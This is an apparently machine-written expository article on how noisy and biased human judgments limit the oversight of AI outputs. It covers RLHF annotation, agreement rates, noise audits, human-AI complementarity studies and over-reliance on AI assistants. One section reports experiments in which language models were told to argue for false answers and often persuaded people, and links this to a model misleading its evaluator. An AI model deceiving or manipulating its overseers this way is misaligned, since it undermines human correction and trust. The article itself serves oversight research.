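# Noisy human feedback as a limit on the oversight of AI outputs

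## Human judgments in AI oversight, and the difference between bias and noise

Human feedback means people's judgments of AI outputs, such as which of two answers is better, whether a summary is accurate, or whether a reply could do harm. Developers use these judgments to train and test AI systems. Evaluators, who may be people or programs doing the same job, are often wrong, and they often disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers. Statisticians divide such errors into bias and noise. Bias, or systematic error, has a consistent direction or a predictable cause, while noise is variation with no consistent direction. Averaging independent judgments of the same thing reduces noise but not bias, so the balance between the two affects how much collecting more opinions can help people supervise AI systems.

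### Where human judgments enter

The best-known use of human feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models. Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes its simplest form. People rank several outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If more than one person ranked the same outputs, the developer combines the rankings, for instance by majority vote. The developer then uses the results to build a reward model, a program that predicts how people would score any output. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

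Most of the raw material consists of pairwise comparisons, because people usually find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the information might be out of date. The person preferred the second answer. From many such choices the reward model infers a hidden score for each answer. The choices determine only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predicted preferences. Developers usually also penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point, because it may otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of giving better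 answers.

Developers also rely on human judgments to decide whether a finished system is good enough or safe enough. Evaluators may grade its outputs directly, or people may label a set of test questions once, and developers then score every new system against those labels. Even when a large language model does the grading (an LLM judge), human ratings remain the benchmark for validating it, as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out. Wrong labels in a test distort what developers believe about the system, though they don't affect its training.

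Some proposals for scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check) have a person act as a judge. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and the person decides which one wins. The hope is that following an argument is easier than answering the question alone. If the verdict is also used to train the systems, a mistaken judge rewards the system that argued for the wrong answer.

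### Bias and noise as parts of one judgment

A simple evaluator-noise model, that is, a mathematical description of how a judgment departs from what it should measure, covers all of these uses:

J = q + b + ε

Here J is the score an evaluator gives, q is the true quality of the output, b is the evaluator's bias, and ε is noise. The noise is random, with mean zero and variance σ², and takes a new value at each judgment. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) applies a version of this equation to hiring panels, peer review and juries of language models. In that version, the bias depends on features of what is being judged, so an evaluator of AI outputs might, for example, overrate confident answers but have no bias about hesitant ones.

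The error in a judgment is J − q, or b + ε. Squaring it gives b² + 2bε + ε². Over many judgments the middle term averages to zero, because ε does, and the last term averages to σ². Hence

mean squared error = b² + σ²

or bias squared plus noise variance. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote the book *Noise* (2021) with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that the equation is "completely trivial" and yet extremely important, since it puts noise on the same footing as bias. He suspected that in many situations noise does more damage. People notice it less because no single judgment reveals it. A bias is easier to see: Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare it to a team of shooters whose shots all land off target in the same area, so that an onlooker could predict where the next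 one will go.

Suppose two evaluators score answers from 0 to 100. The first overrates answers by 6 points on average, with noise of standard deviation 3. The second has no bias, but its noise has a standard deviation of 12. For a single score, the mean squared error is 36 + 9 = 45 for the first evaluator and 144 for the second. Averaging n independent scores of the same answer from one evaluator reduces the noise variance from σ² to σ²/n but does not change the bias.

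| Judgments averaged | Steady but biased (36 + 9/n) | Erratic but unbiased (144/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 144.0 |
| 3 | 39.0 | 48.0 |
| 4 | 38.3 | 36.0 |
| 25 | 36.4 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 36.1 | 1.4 |

The erratic evaluator's average becomes more accurate than the steady evaluator's at four judgments. After a hundred, the steady evaluator's average is still about 6 points off, while the erratic evaluator's is typically off by a little over 1. So the better evaluator for a quick decision on one output can be the worse one for a large dataset.

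Averaging helps only if the judgments are independent and the decision uses the average. An evaluator's second score is not independent if they remember the first. Reviewing *Noise* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Vasant Dhar gives the example of two felons who both deserve five years in prison but receive three and seven. Both sentences are wrong even though their average is correct. Similarly, a safety grader who passes one dangerous output and blocks one harmless output reports an accurate pass rate, but the dangerous output still gets through.

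The steady evaluator's 6 points do no harm when the task is to say which of two answers is better, because they raise both scores equally. Arbuzov makes the same observation about leaderboards, where the top model stays on top if a bias inflates all the scores equally. Bias therefore matters for RLHF when it depends on some feature of the outputs. If an evaluator gives 6 extra points for a confident tone, the bias favors the confident answer in every comparison with a hesitant one, and a reward model cannot distinguish that bias from quality.

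### Noise between people and within one person

Kahneman and his co-authors divide noise further, usually using criminal sentencing as their example. In Science Friday's *A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2022), Kahneman explained that some judges are more severe than others overall, which the book calls level noise. Judges also differ in how they rank cases, with one harder on young defendants and another on old ones. This is pattern noise, the largest source in quite a few situations. The same judge also decides differently depending on mood or time of day, which is occasion noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) restates the book's formula, in which the square of total noise equals level noise squared plus pattern noise squared, with occasion noise counted as part of pattern noise.

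All three have counterparts among people who grade AI outputs. One grader gives low marks to everything. Two graders with the same average mark disagree about particular answers because one dislikes padding and the other dislikes omissions. A tired grader contradicts a verdict she gave an hour earlier.

The terms can mislead, because severity and a dislike of padding are lasting traits that act as biases within one person's judgments. Arbuzov calls everything that stays with an evaluator bias and reserves the word noise for what changes from one occasion to the next. Wahid and colleagues note that a psychological bias becomes statistical bias if most people share it and noise if it differs from person to person. The error that averaging removes therefore depends on who supplies the extra judgments. Averaging ten scores from one severe grader removes much of the occasion noise but none of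 the severity, while averaging scores from ten graders with different temperaments removes much of both, unless all ten lean the same way (shared error).

An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answer. In a noise audit, Kahneman's term, interchangeable employees judge the same realistic cases and the auditor measures how much their judgments differ. At one insurance company, executives expected underwriters' figures to vary by about 10 percent, but they varied by about 55 percent. Bias is harder to measure because measuring it requires a reference label, an answer that everyone agrees to treat as correct.

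In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) applied this method to human labels used to test AI systems. They collected several people's labels for the same questions, such as whether "He drinks milk" describes something plausible, both in a laboratory and from online workers. They found level and pattern noise in both settings, enough to change ChatGPT's measured performance by more than 4 percent and, in some cases, humans' by almost 10 percent. The questions were meant to be easy for any adult, and the audit did not measure noise in the more contested judgments that safety grading requires.

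Some errors come more from the item than from the evaluator. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models a label as the true value plus three error terms, for the item's difficulty, the person's lasting tendencies and the circumstances of the moment. The study fitted this model to 500 items on which four people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, and had reviewed the answers two months later. On the model's log-odds scale, errors varied most between items (standard deviation 0.74), less between people (0.30) and least between rounds of labelling (0.22). An unclear item can lead every evaluator to make the same mistake, which a larger panel would not correct. The study probably understates this danger because it defined errors as departures from the consensus label, so a mistake that all four people made and later upheld would have counted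 as correct.

### When disagreement is a mistake

The equation J = q + b + ε assumes that a true value q exists, as it does for a medication dose or a line of code. The tone of a condolence letter may have no true value, only people's differing preferences, so two evaluators can disagree about it without either making a mistake. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) separate annotation error, such as a misread instruction or a slip of the mouse, from human label variation, their term for legitimate disagreement. Better instructions and interfaces can reduce annotation error. Label variation comes from real ambiguity and differing views, and they argue that nobody should try to remove it.

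Legitimate disagreement seems to be common in the data used for RLHF. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same pairs of answers. By their definition, which left out pairs where people had at most a slight preference, evaluators disagreed about the better answer in 39 percent of one dataset and 24 percent of the other. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. Length alone played a part in 38 and 44 percent of them, unclear requests in about a fifth, and factual errors and other defects in the answers in 14 and 24 percent. The researchers agreed only moderately on how to sort the disagreements, so the exact shares should be read with some caution. Standard reward models predicted a clear winner for the contested pairs, much as they did for the uncontested ones.

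To tell the two situations apart, Chew and colleagues model each person's true answer as a shared value plus a stable personal deviation. One person may consistently find "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another consistently does not. If disagreement is concentrated on particular items, regardless of who judges them, the task behaves as though it has a single answer that is sometimes hard to see. If it is concentrated among particular people or pairs of people, it looks more like a difference in standards. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises a further possibility, taken from survey research, that the person has no stable preference and answers because the form requires it.

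Whether a disagreement counts as an error also depends on what the developer wants the judgments for. Coyne distinguishes three models of their purpose. Under the extension model, evaluators stand in for the designers and should answer as the designers would. The researchers behind OpenAI's InstructGPT wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they screened applicants partly by agreement with their own rankings. On this model, any departure from the designers' view is an error, and it makes sense to average it away.

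Under the evidence model, evaluators supply information the designers do not already have. If that information is a fact, at least one of two evaluators who contradict each other is wrong, and pooling many opinions may help. If it is a community's opinion, a 60–40 split may be the finding itself, and a majority vote would erase it. Under the authority model, evaluators are a representative group, like a small legislature, whose decision counts because of who they are. Within reason, there is no independent right answer for them to miss. Dropping evaluators who disagree with the designers is sensible quality control under the extension model but defeats the purpose of the authority model.

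Coyne would choose the model to fit the question. Coyne would treat human judgments about a drug dosage as evidence about facts, and judgments about offensive language as evidence about community standards. The authority model would apply to whether a system should take sides in a political controversy, and the extension model would often apply to its tone. Many instructions to evaluators don't make clear which model applies. For example, a request to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" doesn't specify whose idea of harm to use. Coyne suspects that some of the low agreement in published datasets comes from evaluators answering different questions. Collecting more such labels would give a more precise average of the answers to those different questions.

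Once the target is settled, anyone who relies on human feedback to supervise AI systems needs to know which of the remaining errors more labels can reduce. Collecting four times as many judgments halves the typical size of independent noise, but a bias that evaluators share may remain however many judgments are collected. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that neural networks often tolerate a good deal of random label corruption, whereas a reward model is likely to learn a consistent shift in the labels. It adds, based on evidence from supervised learning, that a larger dataset does not reliably keep such a bias from growing.

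## How often human evaluators are wrong, alone and with AI help

The simplest check on human feedback is to measure how often two people agree in their judgments of the same outputs. Like a noise audit, this requires no reference label, and developers have published agreement rates since the early language models trained with RLHF. But estimating accuracy from an agreement rate requires an assumption about how the two people's errors are related.

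### What agreement implies about accuracy

In 2022 the InstructGPT team reported that the people who labelled its training data agreed with each other on about 73 percent of comparisons. A second group, whose labels the team did not use for training, agreed on about 77 percent. The same year, Anthropic reported in a paper on its helpfulness and harmlessness data that its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time. Experts who compared pairs of answers to MT-Bench, a 2023 set of questions for testing chatbots, agreed on about 81 percent of the votes that named a winner, or about 63 percent when ties counted as a third possible verdict. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they concern fairly short answers from models much weaker than today's.

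Suppose that one evaluator picks the better of two answers with probability p and another does so with probability q, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If two evaluators are equally accurate and agree at rate a, each is right with probability p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. Agreement of 73 percent then implies that each is right about 84 percent of the time, and agreement of 63 percent implies about 76 percent. Two people who guess agree half the time, so 63 percent is a weaker result than it sounds. Equal accuracy is a doubtful assumption for Anthropic's 63 percent, which compares researchers with crowdworkers. If the researchers were right 90 percent of the time, the crowdworkers would be right only 66 percent of the time. The formula doesn't apply to the lower MT-Bench figure, which allows three verdicts.

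The weakest assumption is that the evaluators' errors are independent. If two evaluators are right with probabilities p and q, independence implies that both are wrong with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Suppose the actual probability is higher by c. The probability that both are right is then also higher by c, so the probability that they agree is higher by 2c, although neither is more accurate. Two evaluators who are each right 75 percent of the time would agree on 62.5 percent of pairs if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong on 11.5 percent of pairs instead of 6.25 percent, they agree on 73 percent, the InstructGPT figure. Evaluators who are each right only 60 percent of the time can reach the same agreement if they are both wrong on 26.5 percent of pairs. Two people who always choose the longer answer agree every time, no matter how often the longer answer is worse.

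Differences in difficulty alone can produce this effect. If half the pairs are obvious and the other half are so close that everyone guesses, each evaluator is right 75 percent of the time and two evaluators agree on 75 percent of pairs, but the formula would infer an accuracy of 85 percent. Since people tend to get the same hard items wrong, 84 and 76 percent probably overestimate accuracy. Where evaluators disagree because their preferences differ, the formula does not measure accuracy.

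### People who contradict themselves

Comparing a person's judgments with each other removes differences in taste between people. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with two datasets of numerical scores, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used a program that measures similarity of meaning to find near-repeats scored by the same person, and they called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. About 20 percent of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36 percent of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The typical evaluator's own inconsistency rate was 37 percent in PluriHarms but 56 percent in PRISM, so a minority of people with many consistent repeats probably lowered the pooled PRISM figure considerably.

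In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, or ratings with no opinion behind them. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people form on the spot. For example, someone was asked to rate a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive, and gave it 87 and then 54. These shares apply only to inconsistent ratings, since the researchers had already set aside the repeats with similar scores.

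PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered different wordings of the same request. People's scores for the two versions were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. In four other pairs, one prompt was clearly more harmful, but about 8 percent of judgments scored it more than 15 points below the other.

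In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent evaluators tended to give lower harm ratings, so these contradictions do not cancel out over many evaluators as noise in the sense of the first section would. People with below-median inconsistency rated harm about 13 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. When the researchers removed the people with high inconsistency, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

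That figure measures how much the labels depend on who supplies them, not whether the new labels are better. Part of the correlation may also be arithmetic, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 can't contradict herself by much. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent evaluators would improve a reward model. They found that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of it. A developer would therefore have to detect it by including repeated items in the work itself, rather than by screening evaluators with a questionnaire.

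### Estimates made by software

Few public preference datasets contain repeated items, so some researchers use software to estimate the datasets' error rates. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) published estimates for five public datasets in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*.

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Samples | Share flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
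| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

No one rechecked the flagged labels. The flags came from Cleanlab, an existing tool for finding mislabelled data, not from the training method the paper proposes. Cleanlab typically compares each label with the prediction of a model trained on other examples, and flags the label if the model confidently predicts something else. A flag can therefore mean that either the label or the model's prediction is wrong.

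The second explanation should be taken seriously for the two highest figures. A model that could not predict which answer people preferred would contradict about half of the labels, and the estimate for SHP is close to half. Pan and colleagues also use scores for single answers, and it can be hard to predict whether someone preferred an answer without seeing the alternative, even if every label is correct. For Anthropic's data, the 63 percent agreement rate implies an error rate of about 24 percent under the independence formula, well below the 39 percent that Cleanlab flagged.

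The low figures may be too low. A model learns any consistent bias in its training labels, so Cleanlab, which relies on the model's predictions, is unlikely to flag that bias as an error. The estimates range too widely, from 1 to 48 percent, and the method is too indirect to support a single error rate for human feedback.

### People and models on the same items

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested human evaluators on 1,918 sentences from a realistic sample of answers by the company's Gemini models. People had already carefully checked each sentence and labelled it accurate or inaccurate, so the researchers could count the evaluators' errors directly. They recruited the 475 evaluators online without selecting for skill at fact-checking, and let them search the web. Individually, the evaluators were right 75.1 percent of the time.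 A majority vote over an average of 5.5 judgments per sentence was right 80.6 percent of the time. If the evaluators' errors had been independent, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90 percent of the time. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7 percent of the time.

The human majority was more accurate than the AI when the AI's confidence was low. The researchers had the AI answer each question up to 50 times and measured its confidence as the share of answers that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62 percent or lower, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the human majority 71.3 percent. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest gave 89.3 percent accuracy overall, more than either achieved alone.

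*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of comparison to a wider range of oversight work. The study collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. Three people judged each item without help, three others with one kind of AI assistance, and three more with a second kind. The items came from eight datasets, and the tasks included deciding whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, judging whether an AI's message was deceptive, answering factual questions, and choosing the better of two replies to a user.

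The researchers reviewed more than forty benchmarks and kept those that were relevant to safety, realistic and available for use, with reference labels at least 90 percent accurate. They also required that a screening model score below 70 percent, since people can add little where a model is nearly always right. This excluded a benchmark on finding hidden backdoors in code, where the model scored 95.8 percent. The results therefore describe tasks that are hard for models, and reading them as a general comparison would probably overstate how well people do relative to models.

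The most common answer among three people working without AI help was right on 62.5 percent of items. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3 percent.

| Share of all items | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Shi and colleagues define two quantities from such a table. H is 1 if the human answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and A is defined the same way for the model's answer. The opportunity is P(H = 1, A = 0), the share of items on which the human answer would correct the model, here 12.7 percent. The risk is P(H = 0, A = 1), the share on which the human answer would replace a correct one, here 15.5 percent. Someone who always knew which source to believe would be right on 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0 percent of items.

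The table also gives a real example of how agreement can overstate accuracy. People and the model were both right or both wrong on 71.8 percent of items. If their errors were independent, accuracies of 62.5 and 65.3 percent would produce only about 54 percent agreement. Someone who applied the formula for equally accurate, independent evaluators to the 71.8 percent figure would estimate each one's accuracy at about 83 percent, roughly 20 points too high.

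People's errors overlapped less with the models' errors than the two models' errors did with each other. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and models, and 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On household tasks that spelled out the objects and actions involved, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that people accepted. In a set of reports about insider trading, Sonnet wrongly labelled as deceptive 31 honest messages that people judged correctly, but it caught 4 deceptive messages that people missed.

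People's ability to correct a model is of limited use unless we can tell when to choose their answer over the model's. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human answer (unaided or assisted), each with several rules for choosing between the human answer and the model's. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. The DeepMind researchers chose between human and model answers successfully on one task, using a fairly well-calibrated confidence measure. Across Shi and colleagues' eight datasets, people only sometimes did better than the model on items where it was uncertain.

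### Over-reliance on an assistant

Giving evaluators an AI assistant is a natural response to human error, but they may over-rely on it by accepting its output when it is wrong. Overall accuracy can hide this, because deferring to most assistants gives the right answer more often than not. Shi and colleagues therefore report human accuracy separately for items that the model got wrong, P(H = 1 | A = 0), and items that it got right, P(H = 1 | A = 1). The first measures how often evaluators correct the model's errors, which is the reason to have a human check.

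They tried two forms of help. In one, Sonnet gave up to three possible answers with short reasons, in random order and without saying how confident it was in them. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, suggested answers to those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

| Kind of help | Overall human accuracy | Accuracy when that model was wrong | Change when that model was right |
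|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people who saw Sonnet's candidates corrected far fewer of its errors. The opportunity for people to correct Sonnet fell from 12.7 percent of items to about 7 percent. Offering alternatives did not protect people when Sonnet's first choice was wrong. On the deception items where Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, only 11 percent of the people who chose a listed candidate chose the correct one, even though they were not told which candidate Sonnet ranked first. Gemini's method often left people little to do except review the model's work. On questions about cultural knowledge, it answered 96 percent of the smaller questions.

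The differences between conditions may not be effects of the assistance. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, with different people in each condition for a given dataset, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned people at random. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people supplied all the unassisted judgments on household tasks, compared with 43 in the Gemini condition. "Wrong" refers to the model's answer in a separate test, not to the advice a particular person saw.

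The effect of assistance varied greatly between tasks. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when laws or medical facts call for treating groups of people differently, where unassisted people did badly. Sonnet's candidates lowered accuracy by 26 points on questions that required looking up facts, but the assistant had no access to search in that condition. For detailed robot plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7 percent without help to 81.2 percent with Sonnet and 84.9 percent with Gemini, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Missing a dangerous output may do more harm than blocking a harmless one, so this shift could make oversight worse even if the total number of errors stayed the same.

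### Verdicts, evidence and arguments for both sides

The form of the help seems to matter a lot. Jain and colleagues tested this on sentences their AI fact-checker was unsure about. They compared ten non-overlapping groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output, such as search results, quotations from web pages, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence.

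The only version that improved overall accuracy showed people the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. On sentences that the AI had judged correctly, accuracy was 79.3 percent with this version and 71.3 percent without help. On sentences that the AI had judged incorrectly, accuracy was 64.0 percent with this version and 61.5 percent without help, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, reaching about 85 percent, but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy was roughly the same as without help.

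People raised the accuracy of the combined system when they had quotations to help them and more judgments were collected per sentence. The DeepMind team again used human verdicts for the sentences on which the AI was unsure and AI verdicts for the rest. The combination was right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 89.3 percent when people worked unaided and 87.7 percent for the AI alone. This is the clearest success among the studies described here, and it came from a task in which the assistant could show people outside evidence that they could assess for themselves.

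Another idea is to present the case for both answers. One of the DeepMind groups saw two versions of the AI's output arguing for opposite verdicts. This removed the over-reliance but also the benefit, and the group did about as well as people with no help. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports somewhat better results from a randomised experiment. Each of 192 participants got four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of the constructed language Lojban. They first answered alone and then questioned an OpenAI language model, which they knew was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked the model directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Before they began, half the participants also read arguments the model had generated for both answers.

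Conversation raised accuracy from 55 to 71 percent, still below the 75 percent that people would have reached by copying the model's original answers. People who had read both sides scored 73 percent and the others 69 percent, too small a difference to establish an overall benefit. However, those who had read both sides moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate on the questions it had got wrong, though this last finding came from an unplanned analysis. Their confidence was also less well calibrated, perhaps because it is reasonable to trust a model that is right three times in four.

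Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model had originally been wrong. In 40 of them, the person had drawn out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. Finding contradictions is a skill, but it would help less against a model whose mistakes are consistent with each other.

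The same researchers also reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model had outscored both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit could have come from a simple rule of answering when you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. That rule works only while people know things that the model does not.

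### Research, practice and feedback

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave evaluators more time and outside sources, which might be expected to reduce over-reliance. They paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions from the same fields, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Everyone saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 and its argument for that answer. GPT-4's answers were right 75 percent of the time. One group also received questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

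The lists of suggested questions did not help, since people who had them scored 73 percent and those who did not scored 74 percent. Ten people who did the research with no AI answer also scored 73 percent, though two of them scored higher than anyone in the main experiment and two scored lower than almost everyone in it. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the questions were likely to guide someone productively, so the experiment is a weak test of what good research guidance could do.

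More troublingly, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and a person who verifies several of them may come to trust the conclusion as well. Participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer showed the same pattern. The randomised comparison had no group that did ordinary research without first seeing an answer, so the experiment cannot show how much of the rise in confidence came from seeing the AI's answer first.

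Practice had a clearer benefit in the DeepMind study. In a later round, people from the same pool rated the full set of sentences without help and were individually right 82.7 percent of the time, up from 75.1 percent in the first round. The AI's quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the harder sentences, and its full output, which included its verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate. Help that suits beginners can therefore become useless or harmful as evaluators improve.

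People may also learn how far to trust a particular assistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer.

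The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, differed in whether participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. With that feedback, the model changed people's minds in the fifth conversation 95 percent of the time if it had been right in every earlier conversation and 61 percent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90 and 89 percent. These participants had not detected that the model that had always been wrong was unreliable, at least not enough to change what they did. Participants had felt least sure about these questions, which made them easier to persuade.

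The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned each student to receive feedback or no feedback. For the last conversation, they chose the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95 percent. The model argued for the wrong answer. The table shows the share of students who adopted it.

| | Model right in the first four conversations | Model wrong in the first four conversations |
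|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, nearly half of the participants gave up a correct and confident belief on the advice of a model that had been wrong every time. The difference between 38 and 48 percent could easily be chance, so the model's record made no detectable difference. A recommendation without conversation was much less persuasive. Among people who received no feedback, it changed the minds of 16 percent if the earlier recommendations had all been wrong and 19 percent if they had all been right.

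Participants without feedback could partly tell true claims from false ones. In the earlier conversations of this experiment, they accepted 81 percent of the model's true claims and 48 percent of its false ones when it disagreed with them. Without confirmation that they had been right to reject false claims, they did not become more cautious later. The fourth experiment, in which everyone received feedback, compared a language model with human advisors who had the same task. The model persuaded people 83 percent of the time and the human advisors 65 percent.

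These models were told to persuade, including by saying false things, so the percentages are not estimates for an ordinary assistant that makes honest mistakes. They are more relevant to overseeing a model that might be trying to mislead its evaluator. The kind of feedback that helped here is also scarce in that setting, because someone who already had the correct answers would have little need for a human evaluator.

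Feedback also made people more likely to accept the previously reliable model's one false claim. Of those who received feedback, 67 percent accepted the claim, compared with 38 percent of those who had never learned how reliable the model was. An evaluator who confirms that an assistant is right on easy questions, and then trusts it on questions too hard to check, could be misled in the same way.

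## Models in which errors depend on how close the options are

An overall error rate does not show which comparisons people get wrong. An evaluator who is right 75 percent of the time might make mistakes only on near-ties, where they matter little, or might sometimes prefer a terrible answer to an excellent one. Most reward models in RLHF are based on a model of evaluator noise in which mistakes are concentrated in near-ties and almost disappear when one option is much better.

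### From hidden values to choices

In this model each option has a fixed hidden value, r_A for answer A and r_B for answer B. An evaluator who looks at the answers perceives each value plus a random error, r_A + e_A and r_B + e_B, and every new look brings new errors. She picks the answer with the higher total. That means she picks A whenever e_B − e_A is smaller than r_A − r_B, so

P(A over B) = F(r_A − r_B)

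where F(x) is the probability that the difference between the two errors falls below x.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a version with Gaussian (bell-curve) errors in 1927. In its simplest case, the errors are independent and have the same standard deviation s. The difference between two errors then has standard deviation s√2, so P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B)/(s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

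Errors can instead follow a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities, such as a river's highest level each year. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors of equal spread has a logistic distribution, which gives

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published an equivalent formula in 1952. When the rationality parameter β is 0, the evaluator picks either option with equal probability, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the better one. With more than two options, the chance of picking each one is proportional to exp(βr). Physicists use the same form, named after Ludwig Boltzmann, to relate the probability of a physical state to its energy, so AI researchers call such an evaluator Boltzmann-rational.

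| Gap in value | Correct choices, logistic, β = 1 | Correct choices, Gaussian errors of the same spread | Correct choices, logistic, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 54.4% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.9% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 86.5% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry versions differ little in the range where people make most of their mistakes.

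In both models, the average loss from mistakes is limited. With β = 1, the evaluator is wrong 45 percent of the time at a gap of 0.2, but each mistake loses only 0.2, so the average loss is 0.09. At a gap of 5, the average loss is 0.03. The average loss is highest at a gap of about 1.3, where it reaches 0.28. For other values of β, the maximum is 0.28/β.

The model also implies that enough independent evaluators can identify the better of two options, however small the gap between them. With β = 1 and a gap of 1, a majority of 11 evaluators is right about 95 percent of the time. At a gap of 0.2, about 270 evaluators are needed for the same reliability, because the number required grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. If the model were accurate, how far humans could supervise AI outputs would depend mainly on the budget for evaluators.

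### What has to be true of people

The model requires all evaluators to share one scale of value, so the results of some comparisons determine the results of others. If people prefer A to B 73 percent of the time and B to C 73 percent of the time, each pair is 1 apart on the scale. A and C are then 2 apart, and people must prefer A to C 88 percent of the time. If some evaluators want brevity and others want detail, their choices may break this rule even if no one makes a mistake.

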